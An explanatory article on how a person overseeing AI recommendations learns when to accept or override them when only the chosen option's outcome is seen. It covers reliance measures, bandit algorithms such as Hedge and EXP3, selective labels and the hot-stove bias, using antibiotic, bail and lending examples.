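# Learning when to rely on AI when only the chosen option's outcome is seen

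## What does an overseer see after accepting or overriding an AI?

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) leave the final decision to a person. The AI recommends a diagnosis, a treatment, a loan or a bail condition, and the person, called here the overseer, accepts the recommendation or overrides it. Over many cases she forms a view of when to follow the AI and when to trust herself. She usually learns how the option she chose turned out, but seldom how the other would have turned out. Statisticians, computer scientists, psychologists and clinical researchers have studied learning from this kind of incomplete evidence, often without AI in mind and under several names.

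### One patient, two antibiotics

Suppose a hospital doctor can treat a bacterial infection with either antibiotic A or antibiotic B. For each patient, she makes a provisional choice, an AI recommends one of the two drugs, and she then makes a final decision. A week later, she learns whether the patient has recovered. On Monday she leans towards A, the AI recommends B, she prescribes A, and the patient recovers. Was she right to override the AI?

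Nobody can tell from that case alone. The potential outcomes framework, which statisticians use to reason about cause and effect, helps explain why. Before the doctor prescribes anything, the patient has two potential outcomes, one under A and one under B. Only the outcome under the prescribed drug actually happens. The other is called the counterfactual outcome, or the forgone outcome in psychology. If recovery is all that counts, there are four kinds of patient: those who would recover on either drug, on neither, only on A, or only on B. Monday's recovery on A rules out "neither" and "only on B", but the patient might have recovered on B too. Had the patient stayed ill, "neither" and "only on B" would have been the remaining possibilities. The doctor can therefore learn that her override did no harm if the patient recovers, or that it did no good if the patient stays ill, but she can't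 learn from one case whether it made a difference.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses potential outcomes to compare human and AI decisions. It adds the assumption that the recommendation can affect the outcome only through the decision. The antibiotic example needs this assumption too, so that antibiotic B works equally well whoever proposed it. The paper studies a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendation in some hearings and not in others. The assumption would fail there if the judge told an arrestee about the recommendation and the arrestee behaved differently as a result.

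### Four kinds of feedback

What the overseer sees after accepting or overriding the AI depends on which of four settings she is in. The table uses a case where her provisional choice differs from the AI's recommendation.

| Feedback | If she overrides the AI | If she accepts the AI | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | Referring a patient to a hospital that never reports back |
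| Partial, or bandit | The result of her own option | The result of the AI's option | Choosing between two treatments |
| One-sided | The truth if her option is the one that reveals it, otherwise nothing | The truth if the AI's option is the one that reveals it, otherwise nothing | Ordering a biopsy, granting a loan |
| Full | The results of both options | The results of both options | Reading scans when a later test settles every diagnosis |

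Which row applies depends largely on the task. If the doctor reads scans for tumours and a later test establishes every patient's diagnosis, the result shows whether her answer and the AI's were correct, whichever one was recorded. This is a classification task, where the correct answer doesn't depend on what anyone decided. When only two answers are possible and the doctor and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right, so hearing whether her own answer was correct also tells her whether the AI's was. With ten possible answers, if she hears only that hers was wrong, she can't tell whether the AI's was right, because both may have been wrong.

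Someone who chooses a treatment or sets a price sees the outcome of only the action taken. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021) point out that earlier work on dividing decisions between people and algorithms had treated those decisions as classification. ("Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine. A player choosing among several machines sees only what the chosen one pays.) To test their method, they took datasets in which an item could have several correct labels, picked one label per item, and revealed only whether that label was correct. They kept the remaining labels for the final scoring. The same items can therefore give full or partial feedback, depending on how much of the labeling is revealed.

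One-sided feedback is studied under the name "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to a toy problem from the early 1990s about a packing plant, where a learner judges apples by their looks and finds out whether one is rotten only by tasting it. In the formal version, which *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) contrasts with ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct label only after predicting 1. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) gives spam filtering, predictive policing and the prediction of reoffending as examples. That paper and the more recent *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) describe apple tasting as a form of partial feedback. An overseer deciding whether to order a biopsy also gets one-sided feedback. She can check both her opinion and the AI's against the truth after a biopsy, but has no result for either if she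 decides against one.

Whether a bail decision counts as classification or treatment depends partly on how it is framed. Ben-Michael and colleagues judge each decision by whether the person would miss a court date or commit a new crime if released without having to deposit money. This makes bail a classification task with one-sided feedback, because the answer is seen only when the judge releases the person on those terms. They concede that the right decision may depend on both potential outcomes. Some people would offend only if released without cash bail, some would offend under either decision, and some under neither. Cash bail prevents nothing when the person would offend under either decision, but it is still counted as correct if decisions are judged only by what the person would do if released without it.

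An overseer can see even less when she decides whether to delegate a task before the AI attempts it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a software engineer who reads a coding agent's confidence report for each feature request, then either delegates the task or writes the feature herself. Her own work costs more but always succeeds. If she keeps the task, the agent never attempts it, so she has no answer to examine and learns nothing about how the agent would have done. The doctor with the two antibiotics has more evidence, because her records at least contain the AI's recommendation of B, which a colleague could examine later.

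### Why only disagreement cases compare the two

On most days the doctor and the AI may well choose the same drug. If both say A and the patient recovers, both did well; if the patient stays ill, both did badly. Either way the score between them doesn't move. The point holds exactly, and a line of arithmetic shows it. Compare a policy of always following the AI with a policy of always following the doctor's provisional choice:

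*difference in recovery rate = share of disagreement cases × average advantage of the AI's option in those cases*

Suppose the doctor and the AI disagree on 300 of 1,000 patients, and in those 300 the AI's drug would cure 60 per cent and the doctor's 50 per cent. Always following the AI would then raise the overall recovery rate by 0.3 × 10, or 3 percentage points. The outcomes of the 700 patients on whom they agree don't affect that figure. The doctor can still learn about antibiotic A from those outcomes, which may help her with a later patient on whom she and the AI disagree, but she can't use them to tell which of the two chooses better.

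In the interim data from the Wisconsin trial, judges decided 943 hearings without seeing the algorithm's recommendation, and their decisions differed from it in 284, about 30 per cent. In 195 of these, the judge released the arrestee without cash bail where the algorithm recommended cash bail, so the arrestee's later conduct is evidence about both decisions. In the other 89, the judge imposed cash bail where the algorithm recommended release without it, so no one learned what those arrestees would have done without cash bail. Statisticians say such records have selective labels, because an earlier decision determined which outcomes they contain.

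An overseer can easily miss all this because agreement feels like confirmation. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may express high trust in a system that agrees with them even when there is no objective sign that they are using it well.

### Appropriate reliance and its two errors

Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's option when it is the better one and overriding it when it is not. Over-reliance is accepting the AI's option when the overseer's own was better, and under-reliance is overriding the AI when its option was better. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) draws this distinction by comparing the AI's advice with the answer the person would have reached alone, and it allows for cases where the two are about equally good. The comparison works for antibiotics as well as for scans. Accepting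 antibiotic B can be appropriate even if it often fails, provided antibiotic A fails more often.

Experimenters have mostly used tasks with a correct answer and defined over-reliance and under-reliance by correctness. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found three ways of doing this. Ten studies count any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and any rejection of correct advice as under-reliance. By this definition, a person who starts with a wrong answer, hears the same answer from the AI and keeps it has over-relied, although the AI changed nothing. Another ten follow *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), in which participants make a first decision, see the AI's advice and then make a final decision. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the first decision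 and the advice coincide. If all three are the same, they argue, no one can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. The last two studies keep all eight combinations and sort them by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed.

The second convention fits the overseer's problem best, because it looks only at disagreement cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same four outcomes. A person who starts with the right answer and gets wrong advice can keep their answer (correct self-reliance) or switch (over-reliance). A person who starts with the wrong answer and gets correct advice can switch (correct AI reliance) or keep their answer (incorrect self-reliance, which is the same as under-reliance). The scheme requires a record of the person's provisional choice. If the doctor sees "B" on the screen before she has thought about the patient, she may never form her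 own view, and then there is no way to tell from the record which cases were disagreements.

How often an overseer follows an AI is, by itself, weak evidence of how good her decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right in 66.7 per cent of cases and people follow it in 66.7 per cent of cases. Their accuracy can range from 33.3 per cent, if every override falls on a case the AI had right, to 100 per cent, if every override falls on a case it had wrong.

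### Good decisions and lucky outcomes

So far, "better" could have meant better as things turned out or better given what the overseer could have known when she decided. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call these outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance, and argue for the latter. If two loan applications have identical details and AI advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults, then under outcome grading it was appropriate to follow the AI in one case and inappropriate in the other, though no one could have told the applications apart. Or suppose a person is right 60 per cent of the time on a task and the AI is right 99.999 per cent of the time. If she is unsure, accepts the AI's answer and hits the rare error, her reliance counts as inappropriate under outcome grading, which seems plainly wrong.

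Grading an overseer by outcomes can also lead to the wrong remedy. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreement cases on a task with two possible answers, and the overseer cannot tell which 80. She accepts 90 recommendations and overrides 10, roughly at random. On average she accepts 18 wrong recommendations and overrides 8 correct ones. She looks mostly over-reliant, and a manager might tell her to be more sceptical. Yet she gets 74 cases right, and she would have got 80 right by accepting everything. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes this contradiction in the results of published experiments. It proposes comparing the overseer with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and separating the loss from accepting too often or too rarely from the loss from accepting in the wrong cases.

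That second loss arises only if something distinguishes the cases. Fok and Weld mention a photographer who trusts a camera's automatic exposure but overrides it in snow, where it tends to err. An overseer who knows only each party's overall track record can do no better than follow the party with the better record.

Strategy grading needs expected results, which nobody observes directly. An experimenter who holds the correct answers can estimate them from many cases. The doctor has to estimate them from single recoveries and failures, and when she and the AI disagree, she learns only about the option she picks, which is her own if she overrides and the AI's if she accepts. To learn how well the AI does in these cases, she must sometimes take its option, and if that option is worse, her patients do worse. Learning theorists count this loss as part of regret, the total reward lost compared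 with always using the best fixed rule.

### Two meanings of "defer"

In everyday speech, an overseer who accepts an AI's recommendation defers to it. In machine learning, "learning to defer" usually means that a system learns when to hand a case to a human expert. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) point out this reversal in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, which is about people deciding when to use an AI's answer. Their training phase gives full feedback, since after each practice question the person learns how both she and the AI did. Both literatures use the term "rejector" for the component that decides who handles a case. For Mozannar and colleagues it belongs to the human and sends cases to the AI, while in learning to defer it belongs to the AI and sends cases to the human.

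Evidence is also missing in the reverse case, where an AI system decides when to rely on a human. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) studies a system that tracks whether a human expert, such as a radiologist late in a long shift, is getting worse. During training, the system sees whether the expert was right on every case. In use, it sees this only for cases it has handed to the expert, and only if someone later verifies the expert's answer. For the other cases, it carries forward the last result it observed.

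## How much slower is learning from the chosen option alone?

Theorists measure the cost of partial feedback by comparing the regret that a learner can guarantee with it and with full feedback. To calculate regret, take T cases with N options in each, and give every option a loss in every case: 0 if the patient would recover on it, 1 if the patient would stay ill. Then

*regret = the learner's total loss − the total loss of the best single option over the same cases*

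For the doctor with the two antibiotics, the options are "my provisional choice" and "the AI's recommendation", so N is 2. Suppose that over 1,000 disagreement cases her own choices would have failed 500 times and the AI's 400 times. If she follows the AI in only some of these cases and 430 patients stay ill, her regret is 30, because always following it would have left 400 ill. T counts only disagreement cases, so a doctor who disagrees with the AI in 30 per cent of cases has to treat about 3,300 patients to reach a T of 1,000.

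Some regret is unavoidable because the learner is compared with whichever option did best in hindsight. Seldin's (2025) textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates this with options that each fail half the time at random. In 1,000 such cases, any strategy fails 500 times on average, while the better of two options in hindsight fails about 491 times on average, and even full feedback would not close that gap of about 9 failures.

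### Hedge, for full feedback

The standard algorithm for full feedback is Hedge, also called exponential weights. It keeps a running total of each option's losses and treats every case in the same way:

1. Give each option the weight exp(−η × its total loss so far), where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number.
2. Choose an option at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
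3. Observe the losses of all the options and add each one to its total.

Suppose η is 0.1, and so far the doctor's own choices would have failed 10 times and the AI's 4 times. The doctor's weight is exp(−1), or 0.37, and the AI's is exp(−0.4), or 0.67, so Hedge follows the AI with probability 0.65. Once the AI has 30 fewer failures than the doctor, that probability is 0.95.

Seldin proves that Hedge's expected regret is at most ln N/η + ηT/2. The first term reflects not knowing at the start which option is best, and a higher learning rate reduces it. The second reflects reacting to chance, and a lower learning rate reduces it. The learning rate that minimizes the sum gives a bound of √(2T ln N), about 37 for two options and 1,000 cases. A sharper analysis halves this to √((T/2) ln N), about 19. The theorem holds even if patients differ from one another and success rates change, provided that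 earlier choices don't affect later losses.

### EXP3, for partial feedback

Hedge can't run on partial feedback, because its third step needs the loss of the option not chosen. EXP3, whose name stands for "exponential exploration-exploitation", puts an estimate in its place:

*estimated loss = observed loss ÷ propensity if the option was chosen, and 0 if it was not*

The propensity is the probability with which the algorithm chose that option in that case. The algorithm otherwise works like Hedge, but uses estimated totals instead of true ones. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) gives the same rule in terms of weights. Only the chosen option's weight changes, which amounts to treating the unseen losses as zero.

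The division corrects for entering zero when an outcome is not seen. Suppose EXP3 currently follows the AI with probability 0.2, and the AI's drug would fail the next patient. One time in five, EXP3 chooses that drug and adds 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 to the AI's total. The other four times it adds 0, so the average is 1, which is the true loss. If it added only 1 for each failure observed, the AI's total would be a fifth of its true size, and an option could look good merely because EXP3 rarely chose it.

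The correction makes the estimates noisy. The less often EXP3 tries an option, the larger the jumps in that option's total. In the proof for Hedge, each case contributes the average squared loss, which is at most 1. In the proof for EXP3, an option with propensity p contributes at most p × 1/p = 1 per case, so the N options together contribute at most N. The bound becomes ln N/η + ηNT/2. With the best learning rate, this is √(2TN ln N), or about 53 for two options and 1,000 cases.

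Both algorithms choose at random, and the guarantee depends on it. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes an opponent who knows the learner's rule and makes the option the learner is about to choose fail and the other succeed. A learner with a predictable rule then fails in all 1,000 cases, although one of the two options would have failed in at most 500. Patients don't act like this opponent, but random choice also provides the known propensities that the estimates divide by.

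### The gap between 19 and 53

Both figures are upper bounds on average regret, not predictions for a typical hospital. Part of the gap between them comes from differences in the proofs. If the simpler analysis is used for both algorithms, the bounds are 37 and 53, a ratio of √2. With the sharper result for Hedge, the ratio is 2√2, or about 2.8. To guarantee the same regret per case, a learner with partial feedback needs twice as many cases by the first comparison and eight times as many by the second. One might guess twice as many, since the learner sees only one of every two outcomes.

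With only two options, partial feedback raises the guaranteed limit on losses by a modest factor, which stays the same however long the learning goes on. With 100,000 cases, the limit is about 186 under full feedback and 527 under partial feedback, so both learners can expect to lose less than one case in a hundred from not knowing in advance which option is better.

Regret in a single run can be much higher than the average. Because the estimates can change sharply, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use a modified version of EXP3 to limit regret with high probability. The limit is 5.15 × √(TN ln(N/δ)), where δ is the chance of exceeding it. For the doctor's 1,000 cases and a 5 per cent chance, the limit is about 442. The constants are loose, but an organisation that deploys one AI once may care more about this limit than about the average.

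### Exploration and exploitation

EXP3's guarantee depends on continuing to try the option that looks worse, though less and less often. Theorists call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which is taking the option that currently looks best. An overseer who never explores has no such guarantee. If the AI's option would cure ten more patients in every hundred and she never takes it, her regret is 100 after 1,000 disagreement cases and 1,000 after 10,000.

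The amount of exploration needed depends on how much the options' success rates differ. Seldin analyses the simplest plan, which is to try both options equally often for a while and then commit to the one with the better record, assuming stable success rates. If the true rates differ by Δ and there are T cases in total, the trial length that minimises his regret bound is 4 ln(TΔ²)/Δ² cases. For 1,000 cases and a difference of 30 percentage points, that is 200 cases. For a difference of 10 points it is 921, so the doctor would still be trying both options for nearly the whole run. Small differences add little regret per patient, but they take so long to detect that they can produce more total regret than large ones.

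This plan requires knowing Δ in advance, but the UCB1 algorithm (for "upper confidence bound") does not. It adds a bonus of √(3 ln t/(2n)) to each option's observed success rate, where t is the number of the current case and n is the number of times it has taken that option, and then picks the option with the higher sum. Suppose the doctor has followed her own choice 180 times, with 60 per cent of patients recovering, and the AI's 20 times, with 50 per cent recovering. The bonuses are 0.21 and 0.63 and the sums are 0.81 and 1.13, so UCB1 would accept the AI's next recommendation despite its poorer record, because 20 cases are too few to rule out that the AI is better.

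When success rates are stable, partial feedback has a disadvantage that the worst-case bounds don't show. Regret measured against the option with the better true rate stops growing under full feedback, but under partial feedback it keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of T. In an exercise by Seldin, the learner still sees only one outcome per case but may choose to see the outcome of an option it didn't use, and regret again stops growing. The continued growth therefore comes from having to use an option to see its outcome, while seeing only one outcome per case does little harm in itself.

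### Many types of case

So far the doctor has been learning only which of the two parties chooses better overall. To rely on the AI appropriately, she must learn this for each type of case, because the AI may be better on children and worse on patients with kidney disease. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyse the most direct approach, which is to run a separate copy of EXP3 for each type. With S types the bound becomes √(2TSN ln N), so it grows with the square root of the number of types. The table gives the guarantees for EXP3 and, by the same reasoning, for Hedge, with two options and 1,000 disagreement cases in all.

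| Types of case | Full feedback | Partial feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 53 |
| 5 | 42 | 118 |
| 20 | 83 | 235 |
| 100 | 186 | 527 |

The regret guarantees of both learners grow with √S, where S is the number of types, but the partial-feedback learner's guarantee stops being useful with fewer types. Tossing a fair coin between two options keeps expected regret at or below 500 in 1,000 cases. At 100 types, with ten cases each, EXP3's guarantee is no better than that, while Hedge's is still below 500. A matching lower bound also grows with √S when the cases are spread fairly evenly over the types, so the growth is not specific to these two methods.

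An overseer can avoid much of this by comparing a short list of rules instead of learning about each type from scratch. The list might include "accept except when the patient has kidney disease" and "accept only when the AI reports high confidence". EXP4, a relative of EXP3, uses each observed outcome to update its score for every rule that might have chosen that option. Seldin gives the bound on its regret as √(2TN ln M) for M rules. With two options and 1,000 cases, the bound is about 96 for ten rules and 166 for a thousand, however many types of patient the rules distinguish. Regret is now measured against the best rule on the list, which may itself be a poor one.

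### Between partial and full feedback

Choosing one option sometimes reveals the outcomes of others. For example, a website visitor who clicks on one advertisement would probably have clicked on a similar one. Theorists represent such situations with a feedback graph, which has a point for each option and a line between two options when choosing either one reveals the loss of both. A graph with no lines represents partial feedback, and one with every possible line represents full feedback. For the graphs in between, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that the lowest regret any learner can guarantee grows as √(αT), apart from logarithmic factors, where α is the size of the largest group of options with no lines among them. Suppose ten drugs fall into three families, and using one drug reveals the outcomes for its whole family. Learning which drug to use would then be about as hard as with three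 unrelated drugs.

A learner might also see no losses by default but be able to ask for the losses of all N options in up to m of its T cases. Its regret is then of the order of T√((ln N)/m), and selecting each case independently with probability m/T is nearly the best way to choose which cases to ask about. With two options, 1,000 cases and 100 requests, the regret is about 83, ignoring constants. This is the same order of magnitude as EXP3's 53, although the learner sees losses in only one case in ten.

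### One-sided feedback and the moving threshold

The apple taster is worse off than the doctor with the two antibiotics. In a feedback graph with arrows, tasting would point to both options and discarding would point to nothing, not even to itself. An overseer of a lending AI is in the taster's position because she gets evidence only when she accepts a loan that the AI recommends or overrides a refusal.

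*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) derives the best policy for a lender whose applicants all look alike. Each loan gains 1 − c if the borrower repays and loses c otherwise, and a refusal counts as zero. If the lender knew the repayment rate, she would lend whenever it exceeded c. She doesn't know it, so she tracks how many outcomes she has seen and what share of those borrowers repaid. A new loan is worth its expected profit plus the value of the information it adds for later decisions, with later profits discounted.

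Suppose c = 0.8 and each applicant counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before. If three of the first four borrowers repaid, the estimated repayment rate is 75 per cent and the next loan loses 0.05 on average. The lender should still make it, because two more repayments would raise the estimate to five out of six, or 83 per cent, and make further lending profitable. If 150 of 200 borrowers repaid, the estimate is also 75 per cent, but the lender should refuse the next loan because a few more repayments would hardly change the estimate.

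Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, proves that this pattern is general. The best policy is to lend only while the estimated repayment rate is above a threshold, which starts out lenient and rises towards c as outcomes accumulate. Wei also characterises how fast the threshold rises and shows that, with a finite number of applicant types, the best policy uses a separate threshold for each. Once the estimate falls below the threshold, lending stops and never resumes, because refusals bring no new evidence. A run of bad luck can therefore make the lender stop permanently when she should have continued, a risk the best policy allows because she discounts the future. If she cares only about her average result over an unlimited future, she should keep accepting some applicants whatever she currently believes.

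### Systems that learn whom to ask

Recent work on online deferral applies these ideas to AI systems that decide, case by case, whether to use their own answer or consult an expert. The papers differ most in the information the system receives.

*To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies one-sided feedback in a system where a language model answers each query and reports one of K confidence levels. The system either releases the answer or sends the query to a human expert, and it learns whether the answer was right only in the second case, after the query has waited in a queue. If the system trusts its current accuracy estimates, a few lucky early answers at some confidence level can make it release every later answer at that level, so it gets no more labels to correct the estimate. The proposed algorithm instead uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's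 accuracy, which rises towards the observed rate as labels come in. Over T queries, its regret grows as √(KT) at worst, apart from logarithmic factors, and only as K log T if the model's accuracy at each level is clearly above or below the threshold for consulting an expert. Matching lower bounds show that no algorithm could do much better. The analysis assumes that the experts are always right and that the costs of errors, reviews and waiting are known.

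UCB1 is optimistic about options it has seldom tried, Wei's lender is lenient towards early applicants, and this algorithm is pessimistic about the model. When uncertain, all three lean towards the action that brings evidence. A human overseer gets that evidence by accepting the AI in some settings and by overriding it in others, so no general rule of caution or openness towards AI would work in both.

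The system sees more in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026). The true outcome arrives in every round, as with a weather forecast, so the system can always score its own prediction, but it sees an expert's answer only if it pays for it. It also learns to correct the answers it buys, for instance by lowering the forecasts of an expert who always predicts too high. An expert can look useless while the system is still learning the correction, and if the system then stops asking, the correction never improves. The algorithm therefore allows for this unfinished learning when it decides whom to ask. Its regret grows no faster than √T × log(T + 1), assuming that buying an answer doesn't change the outcome and that the relevant risks are linear functions of known features.

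DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, study training before deployment, when the correct answers are known but querying the experts is expensive. For each example, the algorithm picks one expert, decides at random whether to query it, and divides the result by the probability of making that query, much as EXP3 does. When some available routing rule fits the data perfectly, the number of queries grows roughly with √T instead of T. In experiments, the algorithm matched the accuracy of full querying with fewer than 40 per cent of the queries. DeSalvo and colleagues also argue that ordinary bandit regret is a poor measure for this problem, because comparison with the best single expert is uninformative when the aim is to send different cases to different experts.

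### Where a human overseer departs from the theorems

Hedge and EXP3 calculate a probability for each option, then choose at random using those probabilities. A doctor overrides the AI because something about the patient worries her, and nobody knows how likely she was to accept its advice in that case. Without that probability, neither she nor an analyst reading her records later can make EXP3's correction. If she mostly accepts the AI's advice on easy patients, its raw success rate will overstate how well it would do across all her patients.

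The algorithms also keep exact totals for hundreds of cases, separated by type if the cases have types, and assume that every loss is reported and measured on a common scale. An overseer who keeps no tally has only her memory, and she may hear about a relapse months later or never. Saketos and colleagues allow for delayed outcomes, but not for outcomes that never arrive after an expert review.

The worst-case bounds hold even if the AI gets better or worse over time, but they only compare her with one fixed option or rule. If an update makes a poor AI good halfway through, "always accept" and "always override" both have mediocre records, so she can have low regret against them and still rely on the AI poorly. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe an alternative that compares her with the best sequence of choices containing a limited number of switches, but its regret bound grows with the number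 of switches.

Finally, the bounds assume that using an option doesn't change how good it will be later. Developers may retrain an AI on the cases in which people used it, and a doctor who always accepts the AI's advice may lose her own skill. *Learning to Use Learners' Advice* (Singla, Hassani and Krause, 2017) studies advisers that learn only when picked. The adviser that would be best in the long run may do poorly at first, get picked less and so improve less. The paper proves that, in the worst case, no method of choosing among such advisers can guarantee that average regret shrinks to zero unless the chooser and advisers coordinate. A small amount of coordination is enough, with the chooser able to withhold some of the feedback from the adviser it has picked.

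## Can a careful overseer stay wrong about the AI for good?

Yes, even if she reasons well about every case. Suppose she keeps an accurate tally and always takes the option with the better record so far. If she overrates the AI, she keeps accepting its recommendations, sees more failures than she expected and lowers her estimate. If she underrates it, she stops accepting them and no longer sees outcomes that could raise her estimate, so it can stay too low for good.

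Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, studied this asymmetry under the name "hot stove effect", which recalls Mark Twain's cat that sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. They showed that simply repeating what has worked can lead a learner to avoid risk and change even if it is neither risk-averse nor resistant to change, though observers usually attribute such behavior to temperament or culture. The bias works against risky and novel options in particular, and a newly installed AI may well be both. An option with variable results is more likely to begin with a bad run, and a novel one has no earlier record to set against it.

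### Sampling less instead of stopping

Many overseers who lose faith in an AI will still use it occasionally. A doctor, for example, may accept its advice when she is busy or has no strong view of her own. Early theory of the effect assumed that the learner drops the disappointing option altogether, but in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) proves that a bias remains as long as a poor first impression leads to a smaller sample.

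In Denrell's example, an option's payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries the option twice. She tries it ten more times if the first two payoffs averaged above zero, but only once more if they averaged below. She then averages all the payoffs. The expected value of her average is −0.141 instead of zero, and 58.7 per cent of learners end with a negative average.

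The bias arises because a bad first impression keeps more weight in the final average than a good one. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more payoffs dilute them, and the expected final average is 2/12, or 0.17. If they average −1, only one more payoff is added, and the expected final average is −2/3. Noisier payoffs make the bias worse, and with a standard deviation of 5, the expected average is −0.705.

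Denrell's theorem holds for any payoff distribution, and a version of it holds for learners who give more weight to recent results. The bias reverses if the learner samples more after a bad start. An organisation that checks an AI more often after early failures and then averages all the results will therefore tend to rate it too highly.

Averaging ignores how small some of the samples are, so Denrell tests Bayesian learners, who start from a correct belief about how good such options tend to be and move away from it only as far as the evidence warrants. Their final beliefs equal the starting belief on average, but most of them end up below it, 53.4 per cent when single payoffs vary as much as the options' true means do and 57.7 per cent when the payoffs have five times that variance. The average does not fall because the low beliefs, which rest on three observations, stay closer to the starting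 belief than the rarer high ones, which rest on twelve. Most overseers in a large hospital could thus end up with a lower opinion of their AI than they started with, even if each had reasoned correctly and the AIs were no worse than expected.

This bias fades as the learner collects more samples. Even if she samples rarely, she will eventually correct her error, so she can stay wrong for good only if she stops sampling.

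### One failure on the first case

Suppose an overseer can either hand a case to an AI or decide it herself, and sees how the AI does only on the cases she hands over. She knows from long experience that she is right 75 per cent of the time. Her belief about the AI's accuracy is a Beta(8,2) distribution, which has the weight of eight successes and two failures, so she estimates that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. Its true accuracy is 85 per cent. Each success she sees adds one to the first number, and each failure adds one to the second. She hands cases to the AI as long as her estimate is at least 75 per cent.

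She hands over the first case, and the AI has a 15 per cent chance of getting it wrong. If it does, her belief becomes Beta(8,3) and her estimate falls to 8/11, or 72.7 per cent, so she decides the next case herself. She learns nothing about the AI from that case, so her estimate stays the same and she decides the following case herself too. She never consults the AI again, and on average she gets ten fewer cases right in every hundred than she would by relying on it.

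Bad luck can also make her drop a good AI later. After *s* successes and *f* failures, she still consults the AI if *s* + 2 ≥ 3*f*. Over an unlimited run of cases, an AI this good has about a 35 per cent chance of failing this condition at some point, and once it does, she never consults it again. If the AI were right only 65 per cent of the time, she would be certain to drop it eventually, after about ten cases on average.

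The mistake would not last with full feedback, where she sees the AI's result on every case, including the ones she decides herself. Her starting belief, arithmetic and rule for choosing stay the same. After the first failure, one success raises her estimate to 9/12, exactly 75 per cent, and she consults the AI again. There is an 85 per cent chance of that on the next case. After 100 more cases her estimate would be about 84 per cent, with less than a 1 per cent chance that it was still under 75.

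The estimate of 72.7 per cent is also sound. If AIs in general vary as Beta(8,2) describes, those that fail their first case are right 72.7 per cent of the time on average, and hers happens to be better than that. Her mistake is to treat it as settled that she is better than the AI, when by her own belief there is still a 47 per cent chance that the AI is better.

Denrell and March point out that slower or less precise learning protects against this error but also means persisting longer with poor options. If the overseer in the example starts with a Beta(80,20) belief, her estimate is still 80 per cent but has ten times the weight. The chance that she ever gives up on the good AI falls from 35 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. But if the AI is right only 65 per cent of the time, she now needs about 55 cases to drop it instead of ten.

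### The overseer who always accepts

Someone who relies on the AI too much can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the hospital has established that its AI is right 75 per cent of the time. A doctor new to the specialty thinks her own judgement would be right 70 per cent of the time, when it would be right 85 per cent of the time, so she accepts every recommendation from her first day. Her error doesn't need an unlucky failure to start it, because she never tries her own judgement. After 1,000 cases she has excellent evidence about the AI's accuracy but still none about her own.

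On a classification task with two possible answers, the overseer could avoid staying wrong about the AI by writing down her own answer before looking at the AI's. Once she learned whether the AI was right, she would also know whether she was. If she were choosing between treatments, she could write down her choice first and still not learn how the treatments she gave up would have turned out.

Partial feedback therefore favours whichever option the overseer is already using, whether or not that is the AI, because she can't compare its results with those of the option she has stopped trying or never tried.

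### When the overseer sees every recommendation

In both examples the overseer has no evidence about one of the two parties. Often she has more evidence than this, because she sees the AI's recommendation whether or not she follows it. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models this situation mathematically, using the decision whether to perform a biopsy as its example.

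Each patient has the disease with a known probability *p*, the prevalence. The overseer forms her own opinion, positive or negative, and the AI gives one too. The AI is one of two types, one better than her and one worse. She knows her own accuracy and each type's error rates, but not which type she has. Her belief, *b*, is the probability she assigns to having the better type. For each patient she combines the two opinions, giving the AI's more weight when *b* is higher, and orders a biopsy if the resulting chance of disease reaches a set threshold.

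If she orders a biopsy, she learns the truth from it and revises *b* by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If she doesn't, she leaves *b* unchanged. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias, a term clinical researchers use for the error in a test's measured accuracy when doctors check some results more often than others.

Suppose the overseer diagnoses 75 per cent of patients correctly, the better type of AI 90 per cent and the worse type 60 per cent, each equally accurate for ill and healthy patients. If she orders a biopsy whenever a patient's chance of disease is at least the prevalence, she will follow the AI when *b*, her probability that it is the better type, is above one half, and her own opinion when *b* is below one half. When a biopsy confirms a positive from the AI, the odds that it is the better type rise by a factor of 0.9/0.6,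 or 1.5. When a biopsy shows that a positive was false, the odds fall by a factor of 0.4/0.1, or 4, which cancels the effect of about 3.4 confirmed positives.

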